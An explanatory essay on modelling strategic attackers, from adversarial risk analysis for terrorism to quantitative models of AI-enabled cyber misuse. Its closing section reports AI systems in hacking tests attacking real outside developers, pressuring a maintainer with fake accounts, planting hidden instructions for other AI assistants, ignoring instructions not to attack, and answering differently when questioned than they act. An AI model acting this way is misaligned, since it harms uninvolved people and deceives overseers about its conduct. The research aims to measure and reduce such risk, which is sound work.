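To get this result, the analyst must assume that each side knows the other's options, aims and beliefs, and knows that the other knows them. Game theorists call this common knowledge. They can weaken this assumption by supposing that the attacker is one of several types and that the defender does not know which. But the usual solution, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, still requires both sides to know the same probabilities for the types. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorism, because enemies would in effect have to tell each other their private judgements.

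Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, add several other objections to game theory. A game may have more than one equilibrium, and the two sides may act on different ones. Experiments have repeatedly found that people do not behave as the theory prescribes. Defences based on the theory also tend to be expensive, because it assumes an opponent who calculates perfectly and does as much damage as possible. Banks and colleagues acknowledge that none of these objections is decisive and that game theorists have worked hard to answer them.

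The last effect is large in the invented example. Against the best division of the defence, a perfectly calculating attacker succeeds 35 per cent of the time. An attacker with a sensitivity of 2 makes many poor choices, often does not attack, and succeeds only 26 per cent of the time. A defender who planned for the first attacker would overstate the risk from the second by about a third.

### Putting probabilities on the attacker's reasoning

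David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009 as an alternative that does not assume common knowledge. The analyst advises only one side and treats the opponent's aims, beliefs and way of deciding as uncertain. Banks and colleagues distinguish three things the defender may be unsure about: how an attack would turn out once both sides have acted, what the attacker wants and believes, and how the attacker makes decisions. An attacker might look for an equilibrium, follow a habit or choose at random. The defender can give each possibility a probability and combine them.

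Rios and Rios Insua illustrate the method with invented numbers for hijacking. The defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights, and the terrorists, who don't know what she has chosen, decide whether to attempt a hijacking. The defender thinks an attempt would have a 10 per cent chance of success with marshals on board and an 80 per cent chance without. She is less sure how the terrorists see it. She thinks the more likely of two types of terrorist values a successful hijacking at 50 to 100 points and not trying at 0 to 50. She thinks this type puts the chance of success at 0 to 50 per cent with marshals and 50 to 100 per cent without.

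The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw one value at random from each range.
2. Find the terrorists' best choice for those values.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Use the share of draws in which attacking was best as the attack probability.

The result is 84 per cent for the first type and 39 per cent for the second. The defender thinks that the first type is four times as likely, so the overall probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 84 + 0.2 × 39, or about 75 per cent. She can then compare the two options, using a scale on which 100 is the best result for her:

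| Chance of a hijacking attempt | Value with marshals | Value without marshals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 31 per cent | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 75 per cent | 74 | 46 |
| 100 per cent | 72 | 28 |

Marshals are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31 per cent. Both types of terrorist are more likely than that to make an attempt, so the defender doesn't need to know which type she faces.

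The ranges change the prediction. If the analyst replaced each range for the first type with its average, attacking would be worth about 21 points to the terrorists even if they were certain that marshals were on board, while not attacking would be worth about 17. The analyst would conclude that this type always attacks. The 16 per cent chance of no attack from this type comes from the defender's uncertainty about its aims and beliefs. Similarly, the logit rule can describe an attacker who always picks the best option, but whose values the defender knows only with a certain kind of random error.

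The terrorists' choice also depends on whether they expect marshals, so the defender has to model how they would analyse her decision. For that she needs to know what they think she expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender has no more information and treat all the possibilities there as equally likely. They then check whether a different assumption would change the advice. Banks and colleagues cite evidence that people seldom reason more than two levels deep, except in highly structured games such as chess.

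In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, the defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and an attack on either would fail half the time. She believes that the attacker overestimates the protection at site 1, so she moves 15 per cent of her resources to site 2. An attack would now fail 35 per cent of the time at site 1 and 65 per cent of the time at site 2. The attacker sees the move but does not know how she first divided the resources, and the calculation gives a 94 per cent chance that he attacks site 2. Her overall chance of avoiding damage rises from 50 to about 63 per cent, but she is worse off than before if he attacks site 1.

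The equal division would be best if the attacker knew how the defender had divided her resources. The other 13 percentage points come entirely from his mistake. If she has misread him and he attacks site 1, the attack will succeed 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the equal division. She does better than with the equal division as long as the chance that he attacks site 1 is below one half, so her judgement of him can be fairly rough, but it has to be right about which site he prefers.

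Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker can see the whole defence before acting, adversarial risk analysis and a game-theoretic Bayes-Nash equilibrium recommend the same defence, provided that the defender uses the same probabilities for the attacker's possible aims and beliefs in both methods. In that case, adversarial risk analysis adds a procedure for estimating those probabilities. The two methods can give different answers when neither side sees the other's choice before acting.

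Supplying the inputs takes a lot of work. Even a simple version needs probability distributions for the attacker's aims, for what he thinks each attack would achieve, and for what he expects the defender to do. Modeling one more level of reasoning replaces the last distribution with three others about how he sees the defender.

The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of possible defences, because the defender has to predict the attacker's response to each one. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) points out that real defenders make several decisions at once and that outcomes are more varied than success or failure.

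The 2023 National Academies committee thought the method was better suited to a few opponents whose aims and abilities analysts know fairly well, such as North Korea threatening the United States, than to opportunistic terrorists. The method would still miss an opponent the defender has not thought of, such as the elite group in Brown and Cox's example.

### Choosing a defence without a single probability

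If the defender cannot settle on one attack probability, she can look for a defence that works well over a range of them. This is called robust choice. She lists the attackers or probabilities that she considers possible and calculates how each defence would do against every one. For the invented attacker, she might be unsure about the sensitivity:

| Attacker's sensitivity | Success with no new defence | Success if only A is protected | Success if both are cut to 0.35 |
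|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Cutting both to 0.35 is at least as good in every row, so the defender can choose it without estimating the sensitivity.

But that advice is only as good as the list of possibilities. Every row assumes that successes with A and B are worth the same to the attacker. If a success with A were worth three times as much, perhaps because the target is famous, an attacker with a sensitivity of 10 would still choose A 72 per cent of the time after the defender had protected it. Protecting only A would then reduce the attacker's overall chance of success to 0.28, compared with 0.35 for protecting both. The analyst who used fixed attack probabilities also predicted this, and would be right about this attacker.

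When no defence is best in every case, the defender needs a rule for choosing, and reasonable rules can lead to different choices. Suppose the defender in the hijacking example knows only that the chance of an attempt is between 0 and 50 per cent. Her worst result is 76 points with marshals and 64 without them, so she should use marshals if she wants the best worst case. But she might prefer to limit her regret, which is how far her result falls short of the best she could have achieved. Her regret could reach 20 points with marshals, if nobody attempts a hijacking, but only 12 without them, if the chance of an attempt is 50 per cent. By this rule, she should not use them.

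A very wide range also favours caution regardless of what must be given up, because one terrible possibility can determine the choice even if it is extremely unlikely. The hedge that Brown and Cox recommended in their two-plan example had this drawback.

Analysts can often get much of the benefit by varying the uncertain numbers and seeing when the recommendation changes. Edmunds and colleagues did this by solving Red's tree for many combinations of weights. Rios and Rios Insua cite a study by von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan that applied this approach to defending airliners against shoulder-launched missiles, but warn that the approach may need too much computing in complex problems.

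### Comparisons on the same problem

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of them to the same illustrative problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and their conditional probabilities that analysts can update with evidence. The paper compares each method's assumptions, the probabilities it requires, and the risk it calculates.

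It is hard to judge directly how likely each attack is, especially when the attacker adapts to the defence. Adversarial risk analysis and similar methods split this judgement into smaller ones about what the attacker wants and believes. They also show how the risk shifts when the defender changes something.

Smaller questions are not necessarily easier to answer correctly. An intelligence analyst may have good evidence about which targets a group has been watching but almost none about how it values success. *Outthinking the Terrorists*, a book chapter on counterterrorism decisions, considers searching intelligence documents by computer for signs of what is actually happening, in addition to asking experts for probabilities and modelling the terrorists' decisions. This evidence is more direct and could help correct the results of either of the other two methods.

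Container screening was an illustrative example, so the comparison could not show which method best predicts what attackers do. Kucik and Paté-Cornell came closer to such a test when they modeled the Philippine government's conflict with an armed group on the island of Mindanao. They used information from the American and Philippine armies to draw a decision diagram for each side, then simulated three years of the two sides responding to each other. They compared the results with what had happened there. The National Academies committee thought analysts could model nuclear conflicts between countries in a similar way, but that a terrorist organization spread over several countries would probably be harder to model.

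## AI misuse models and the attackers in them

Criminals and spies who use AI are strategic opponents too. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to estimate how much harm they could do, using methods descended from reactor safety studies. Most of this work concerns uplift, the increase in an attacker's capability or activity from using AI. The most detailed estimates are for hacking, which happens often enough that analysts can compare some of their figures with records.

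### Why test scores were not enough

AI developers have mostly handled dangerous capabilities with if-then rules. If tests show that a new AI system has reached a certain level of skill, for example at finding flaws in software, the company adds safeguards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that a test score measures a source of risk rather than the risk itself. The score does not show how many criminals would use the skill, whom they would attack, or how much harm the safeguards would prevent.

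Most of the team works at SaferAI, a research organization specializing in AI risk management. They want regulators to be able to set numerical limits, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did for aircraft. Under its 1988 guidance, failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

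Legislators have begun to ask for this kind of analysis. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, calls on signatories to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define the state of the art and that specialists disagree about what it is. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars of damage. A developer could hardly show that a risk falls below the billion-dollar threshold without estimating the damage in dollars. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

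Murray and his co-authors borrow heavily from reactor studies. They cite Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk and the *Fault Tree Handbook*, and combine fault trees, event trees, expert elicitation and random sampling much as reactor analysts do.

### Six steps to a dollar figure

The SaferAI method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
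2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that reached a given level on the benchmark.
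6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the yearly harm.

The quantities fit together in one equation:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × harm per success

The first two factors together give the frequency of attacks, which corresponds to the frequency of initiating events at a reactor. Murray and colleagues separate them because AI could draw in new attackers or let each attacker work faster.

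The method models the probability of success in the most detail. AND gates join most steps of an attack, because a hacker has to both enter the network and run malicious code there. OR gates join alternatives that a hacker can try together, such as tricking an employee and exploiting a software flaw. The method adds a third type, the CHOICE gate, for routes that rule each other out. A thief might smuggle data out in disguised network traffic or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but trying both would risk exposure.

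Suppose the two routes work with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. An OR gate gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.65. A CHOICE gate gives 0.5 if the thief always takes the better route and 0.4 if the thief picks at random. The analyst therefore has to specify how the attacker chooses at each CHOICE gate.

The SaferAI team elicits estimates from experts using a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group, then answer again. They give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. A typical question takes one benchmark task and asks how likely a criminal group would be to complete a step of the attack if this were the hardest task its AI system could solve more than nine times out of ten.

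In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process. Taking all the values from the same expert preserves some of the correlation between the quantities, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed.

### A ransomware gang's year

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They published one baseline in full. In it, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly a million dollars attacks companies of 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in internet-facing software, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

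The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. The estimates draw on industry surveys, police and government reports, and an expert's review:

| Step | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.6 |
| Run malicious code | 0.5 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.7 |
| Move to other computers | 0.65 |
| Collect the data | 0.9 |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 0.9 |
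| Map the network and send the data out | about 0.72 for the two together |
| Encrypt files and disable backups | 0.8 |

The product is 0.064. The team assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year. A successful attack costs the victim about 650,000 dollars in recovery and an average of 165,000 in ransom, since about 30 per cent of victims pay and the average payment is around 550,000. With the total rounded to 0.8 million, the baseline is

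10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The team then checked whether the ransom income was plausible. The ten groups would collect about $20 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at the same rate, total ransoms would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The check is loose because five groups making 400 attempts each would produce the same income as ten making 200.

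The team also tested a reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was to assess, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is some evidence that a specialist can recognize a bad baseline figure. It is harder to judge what happens when the gang gets a capable AI system, because no specialist has much experience with that.

### Nine attacks and two benchmarks

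The attackers in the nine scenarios range from amateurs to governments. An amateur uses email fraud to redirect a company's invoice payments. Small groups steal data with bought passwords, or break into networks and sell the access. Larger gangs flood websites with traffic or hold companies to ransom, with separate models for small and large companies. State hackers sabotage a small or a large electricity network, and the best-resourced state hackers steal weapons designs.

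Murray and colleagues measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team had taken. BountyBench uses real flaws for which software projects had paid rewards. They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the state of the art in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of Cybench and the best detection rate they knew of on BountyBench was 12.5 per cent. The other was a hypothetical system that had saturated both benchmarks, meaning it could reliably do even the hardest tasks they used.

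Those scores are more than a year old. AI systems are much better at hacking in late 2026, so the study's "state of the art" no longer describes what an attacker could use. The method also depends on benchmarks that AI systems haven't saturated. Once they can do every task in a benchmark, a risk model based on it gives the same risk estimate for all of them, however much they differ, and the experts have to start again with harder tasks.

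The estimated harm with the AI of October 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for email fraud by amateurs, because AI could already write convincing personal messages and gather information about the targets. The estimates rose further with saturated benchmarks. The increase came mainly from a higher chance of success in some scenarios and from more attackers or greater damage in others, but never mainly from more attempts per attacker.

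The study gave little support to the idea that AI lets criminals move up to bigger victims. The number of gangs attacking small companies grew, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for electricity networks were mixed.

In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage, the estimated harm fell. Better tools might conceivably hinder a skilled spy, but part of the fall seems to come from how the team made the estimates. Only the model of ransomware against small companies used human experts. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and each had to make 50 sets of estimates. For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. These simulated experts sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline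 included a small chance of very large values, narrowing the range lowered the average even if the most likely value stayed the same.

For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans therefore expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The humans also made mistakes. One gave a figure only a third of the baseline for a quantity that AI was supposed to increase, and another gave the same answer for every task regardless of difficulty.

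The simulated experts' ranges for this scenario were also very wide:

| AI available to the gangs | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art, October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Both benchmarks saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row's most likely value almost equals the baseline of 102 million, but AI may still have made a difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, and in a lopsided distribution the most likely total can be far from that product. The team compared averages instead of most likely values, and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

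### When better odds bring more attackers

The equation treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as separate factors. Murray and colleagues say they do not measure the link between the two, although one could expect more people to attack when attacks are more likely to work.

Suppose 100 attackers make two attempts each per year, a tenth of the attempts succeed, and each success costs a million dollars:

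| Case | Attackers | Chance of success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 10 per cent | $20 million |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 100 | 20 per cent | $40 million |
| The better odds also double the number of attackers | 200 | 20 per cent | $80 million |

An analyst who left out the newcomers would miss half of the final loss. Analysts using the SaferAI method can avoid this mistake because the experts also estimate how many attackers there would be at each level of AI. A careful expert could estimate 200 attackers, which would bring the estimated loss to 80 million.

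The answer is then fixed for that level of AI, however, even if defences improve. Suppose companies in the last row install better detection, which brings the chance of success back to 10 per cent. The model still has 200 attackers, so its expected loss falls from 80 to 40 million dollars. If the 100 newcomers give up because hacking no longer pays, the loss really falls to 20 million. If 100 attackers instead move to companies without the new detection, where they still succeed 20 per cent of the time, the loss falls only to 60 million. The detection system is therefore worth 20, 40 or 60 million dollars a year, depending on how the attackers respond. Brown and Cox raised the same difficulty about terrorism, where the data are much poorer.

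The nine scenarios are separate models, so none of them can represent an attacker who switches from one kind of attack to another, as real criminals do. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a gang that used to steal and encrypt its victims' files and now increasingly just steals them. They conclude that analysts will have to keep revising and replacing the models. They also leave out new defences, because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and they assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system. Both simplifications push the estimates up. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, which would matter more if safeguards improved.

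The team's check on ransom income could be developed into a better model, in which the number of attackers is an output. After costs, each gang member would earn perhaps 150,000 dollars a year, compared with about 30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia. The team used this comparison only to show that the baseline was plausible. But if AI doubled the gangs' success rate, it would also roughly double their income. An analyst could estimate how many more people would join at that wage, or how many members would leave if a new defence halved their income.

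### Routes that nobody listed

Analysts who build Bayesian networks usually add a "leak" term to a gate to cover causes they have not listed. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they have not included every possible path.

Leaving out the leak term matters more when the listed routes are well defended. Suppose a hacker has two listed ways into a network, each with a 30 per cent chance of working, and that unlisted ways work 10 per cent of the time. The chance of getting in is 51 per cent without the leak term and 56 per cent with it, so leaving it out makes little difference. If the defender then cuts the chance for each listed route to 5 per cent, the chance of getting in is about 10 per cent without the leak term and 19 per cent with it, so the model without the term understates the risk by almost half.

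Even 19 per cent may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that the unlisted routes work as often as before. Hackers who find the usual routes closed will look harder for others, and AI could help them search. In a reactor, by contrast, fixing the listed accident sequences does not make the unlisted ones more likely.

Experts' estimates may already include some unlisted routes. If an analyst asks for the chance that a state hacker gets into a network by any means, the answer can include methods that nobody has named. The team therefore avoids splitting a step when the split would lose more than it gained. It modelled the most skilled attackers in less detail than the others because their methods vary widely and are often secret.

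Attacks with no history cause a different problem. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium-processing plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero even if AI makes the attack possible. Murray and colleagues use this example to explain why their method works better for attacks that already exist. They expect novel attacks to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but a slow-moving regulator would need to look further ahead.

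### Bands instead of single numbers

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) think it is a mistake to seek precise probabilities for events with little or no history. In their framework, PRA for AI, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as one per power of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each placement.

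The framework is designed to find hazards that a list of familiar attacks would miss. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, much as in an event tree, and backward from the harms, much as in a fault tree. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray and colleagues call this approach systematic but worry that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

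Wisakanto and her co-authors explain that they could not simply reuse the reactor method because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An engineer can do this with a power grid, treating it as generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. An AI system's behaviour may also change with further training or a new release. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

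To estimate likelihood, they suggest multiplying three probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Bands show the uncertainty in each probability, which grows quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. If the first probability is between 0.1 and 1 and the other two are each between 0.01 and 0.1, their product can be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100.

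Bands do not solve the problem of the strategic attacker. The second factor is an attack probability, which can change when the defences do. In the example with 100 attackers, the losses of 20, 40 and 80 million dollars all lie between 10 and 100 million, so an assessor using one band per power of ten would record no change. Bands this wide are sensible if the inputs are poor and the aim is to separate a nuisance from a catastrophe, but they do not help somebody decide whether to buy the detection system.

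### A network for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published earlier in 2026 by Krystal Jackson and several co-authors, starts from the decision a regulator has to make. It proposes a Bayesian network that estimates the probability that a cyber threat involving AI has crossed a set limit. Crossing that limit could trigger a mandatory audit or a pause in deploying the AI system.

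SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but each one follows the steps of one kind of attack. Jackson's network represents the wider system, including the defences, so an analyst can change a defence and see how that affects the probability of crossing the limit. Jackson's network can also separate different kinds of uncertainty, which makes it easier for an outsider to examine why the estimate is high.

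The later workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues describes the drawbacks. The arrows in an ordinary Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the model cannot show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. An analyst could get around this by repeating the variables for each month, so that January's attacks influence February's defences and those influence March's attacks. But each repetition adds more probabilities to estimate, and the networks already need many. A yes-or-no variable that depends on five others needs 32 probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

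### What the modellers think is missing

The workshop brought together 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. People who worked on all three approaches helped write the resulting paper, published in September 2026, so much of the criticism comes from the modellers themselves.

One complaint was that most models treat their inputs as independent. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a lot or a little, and an attack has two steps that each succeed 90 per cent of the time if it helps a lot and 10 per cent if it helps a little. Each step succeeds half the time on average, so a model that treats the steps as independent gives the attack a 25 per cent chance of success. The correct figure is 41 per cent, because both steps succeed 81 per cent of the time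 if AI helps a lot and 1 per cent if it helps a little, and the two cases are equally likely.

The SaferAI method can avoid this error because it asks for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, an expert should answer 82 per cent for the second step, which makes the probability of both steps succeeding half of that, or 41 per cent. But the number of pairs that may be linked grows quickly with the size of the model, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that estimating all the links could add more uncertainty than it removes, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

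Testing can also introduce a common-cause failure. If evaluators do not bring out everything an AI system can do, its benchmark score will be too low, and so will every estimate based on that score. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other input in their models.

Participants also criticized the models for being static. An intrusion can last for weeks while both sides adjust, and tactics change from month to month. One remedy is to simulate individual attackers and defenders, and another is to replace simple models often. Most participants thought that models should be updated after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, not only on a schedule. They doubted that the field has enough money and staff to keep up.

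Validation was harder still, because the AI catastrophes that worry regulators have not happened and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts can vary the inputs to see which ones change the answer, but a model whose answer barely changes can still be wrong. Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing one part at a time. In an uplift study, researchers give novices a hacking task, let only some of them use AI, and measure the difference in performance. An analyst could compare the result with the risk model's estimate for the same step. Nobody can run such a study on a government's best hackers, and any study would cover only the AI systems available at the time.

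Using AI systems as experts is also difficult because they would be helping to estimate the danger from systems like themselves. Participants disagreed about using them, because human experts who know both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce and expensive.

Workshop participants thought that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because the models cover only some of the possible attacks. A company can use a lower bound to compare safeguards, but it needs an upper bound to show that an AI system is safe enough to release. An incomplete estimate can still exceed the true risk if the figures in it are too high, and Hellman's estimate could have this problem. Some of SaferAI's figures may also be too high, because they assume unrestricted access to AI and no new defences.

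There was growing agreement that the field needs several models. Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models that rest on different assumptions. If two AI risk models give different estimates of total damage but both rank safeguard A first, a company can still choose A. This works only if the models don't share an error that changes the ranking. For example, three models that all hold the number of attackers fixed could all rank the wrong safeguard first, because none accounts for attackers who go elsewhere. The comparison would be more convincing if at least one model included attackers' responses to the safeguards.

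An attacker might also read the results. Workshop participants favoured publishing general findings but sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted bodies, partly to avoid giving criminals a guide. Withholding the scenarios makes it harder for outside experts to correct the numbers.

### Why publish uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues published their estimates partly so that others could challenge them. Experts can use a table of estimates to find exactly where they disagree, as they can with an event chain for nuclear war. Without numbers, two specialists may agree that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware even though one expects a 20 per cent rise and the other a tenfold one.

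People can also notice when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly totals barely move, the modellers have to explain why. One of the SaferAI models predicts that each ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks once AI systems can do all the BountyBench tasks. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for security companies to see in their data. But it would be hard to tell how much of a rise was due to AI, because AI systems, criminals and defences are all changing at once.

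They also plan to register predictions before uplift studies. These studies are a cleaner test because the experimenters decide who gets the AI system. An uplift study can show whether AI makes a novice more likely to break into a network, and by how much. But because the experimenters also recruit the participants, it cannot show how many people would take up hacking because their chances had improved.

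## AI systems that may act strategically themselves

In the misuse models, a person decides to attack and uses an AI system as a tool. AI systems can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, an AI system attacked a real software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

In a risk model, an analyst can treat an AI system that may act strategically as a component, like a pump, and measure its failure rate in repeated trials. Alternatively, the analyst can treat it as a strategic opponent, like a terrorist group. Trials reveal much less about an opponent, because it may behave well only while somebody is watching.

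### A fault tree for superintelligence

In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) applied to AI the technique they had already used for mistaken nuclear launches. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every kind of intelligence. They focused on one way this could happen, through an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. Below the top event, the model combines conditions in the AI system with conditions in how people research, develop and manage it. An influence diagram, which adds decisions to a graph of causes, shows where people could intervene.

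Barrett and Baum published the paper in a journal in 2017 as a foundation for later calculations, with most of the numbers still missing. Nothing resembling a superintelligence existed, so there were no failures to count. They also couldn't borrow records from other industries, as Rasmussen's team had done for valves, because no other industry had similar parts. That left expert judgement, and experts disagreed about whether such a system was even possible. Jackson and colleagues see a similar limit in the wider literature on AI catastrophes. That literature describes actors, capabilities and pathways, but regulators can hardly use it directly to set risk thresholds or prioritise safeguards.

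Better data would not remove every difficulty. Suppose, in a much smaller tree, that a catastrophe requires a sufficiently capable system, harmful aims, and a failure of the system's containment. If each has a probability of 0.1 and they are independent, the AND gate gives 0.001. But a system with harmful aims might search for weaknesses in its containment, as a saboteur would at a reactor. If containment fails half the time against such a system, the probability of catastrophe is 0.005. An engineer who had tested the containment only with harmless systems could not know about this higher failure rate.

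### Running the same crisis a thousand times

An analyst can run an AI system through the same nuclear crisis scenario a thousand times, which is impossible with a president. If the system attacks in 600 of the runs, its attack rate in that scenario is 60 per cent, give or take about three percentage points.

An analyst can also replay an AI system's near miss. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, investigated four incidents from its own hacking tests, separate from the one at AISI. In each, a faulty setup had left a system connected to the real internet. One system, an internal research model, broke into outside accounts, then identified them as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Historians cannot run a similar experiment to settle how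 close Savitsky came to firing his torpedo.

Rare behaviour is harder to measure. A harmful answer that appears once in a million prompts will probably not turn up in a test of 10,000, but a service that handles a billion prompts will produce it about 1,000 times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to extrapolate from the small test to the large service. It uses each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour. That chance can be far too small to measure by sampling answers. But a language model generates text by giving a probability to every possible next word, so for a short, specific answer an analyst can calculate the chance by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words.

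Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 10 million, the riskiest of 1,000 one in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 one in 100,000. If the pattern continued, the riskiest of 100 million prompts would produce the harmful answer one time in ten. The real method fits an extreme-value distribution, which hydrologists also use to estimate the size of floods larger than any on record.

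The forecast depends on future prompts resembling the test prompts. The paper suggests drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and correcting the forecast as new data arrive. The forecast would still be too low if criminals searched for prompts that trigger misbehavior. It would also be too low if the system misbehaved only when it had an opportunity that never arose in the tests, much as Brown and Cox's patient attacker waits for favorable conditions.

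A failure rate estimated from past behaviour also depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as the four, which consisted of seven runs. That is one run in 69 million, but in most of the transcripts the system had no route to the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access, which would make the rate one in 1.3 million. The analyst needs the rate among runs in which the system had both internet access and a reason to attack, and there would be far fewer of those.

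### Replaying the July incident

The exercise at AISI was a capture-the-flag task, in which the hacker has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and the safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI found no real-world harm, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

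Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the most serious run in a simulator without internet access. Long tasks produce more text than an AI system can process at once, so software periodically replaces the older text with a summary. The AISI team went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited its summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with 25 runs at each of nine levels of editing.

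Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. But when the team stopped and asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. An analyst who relied on those answers would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack.

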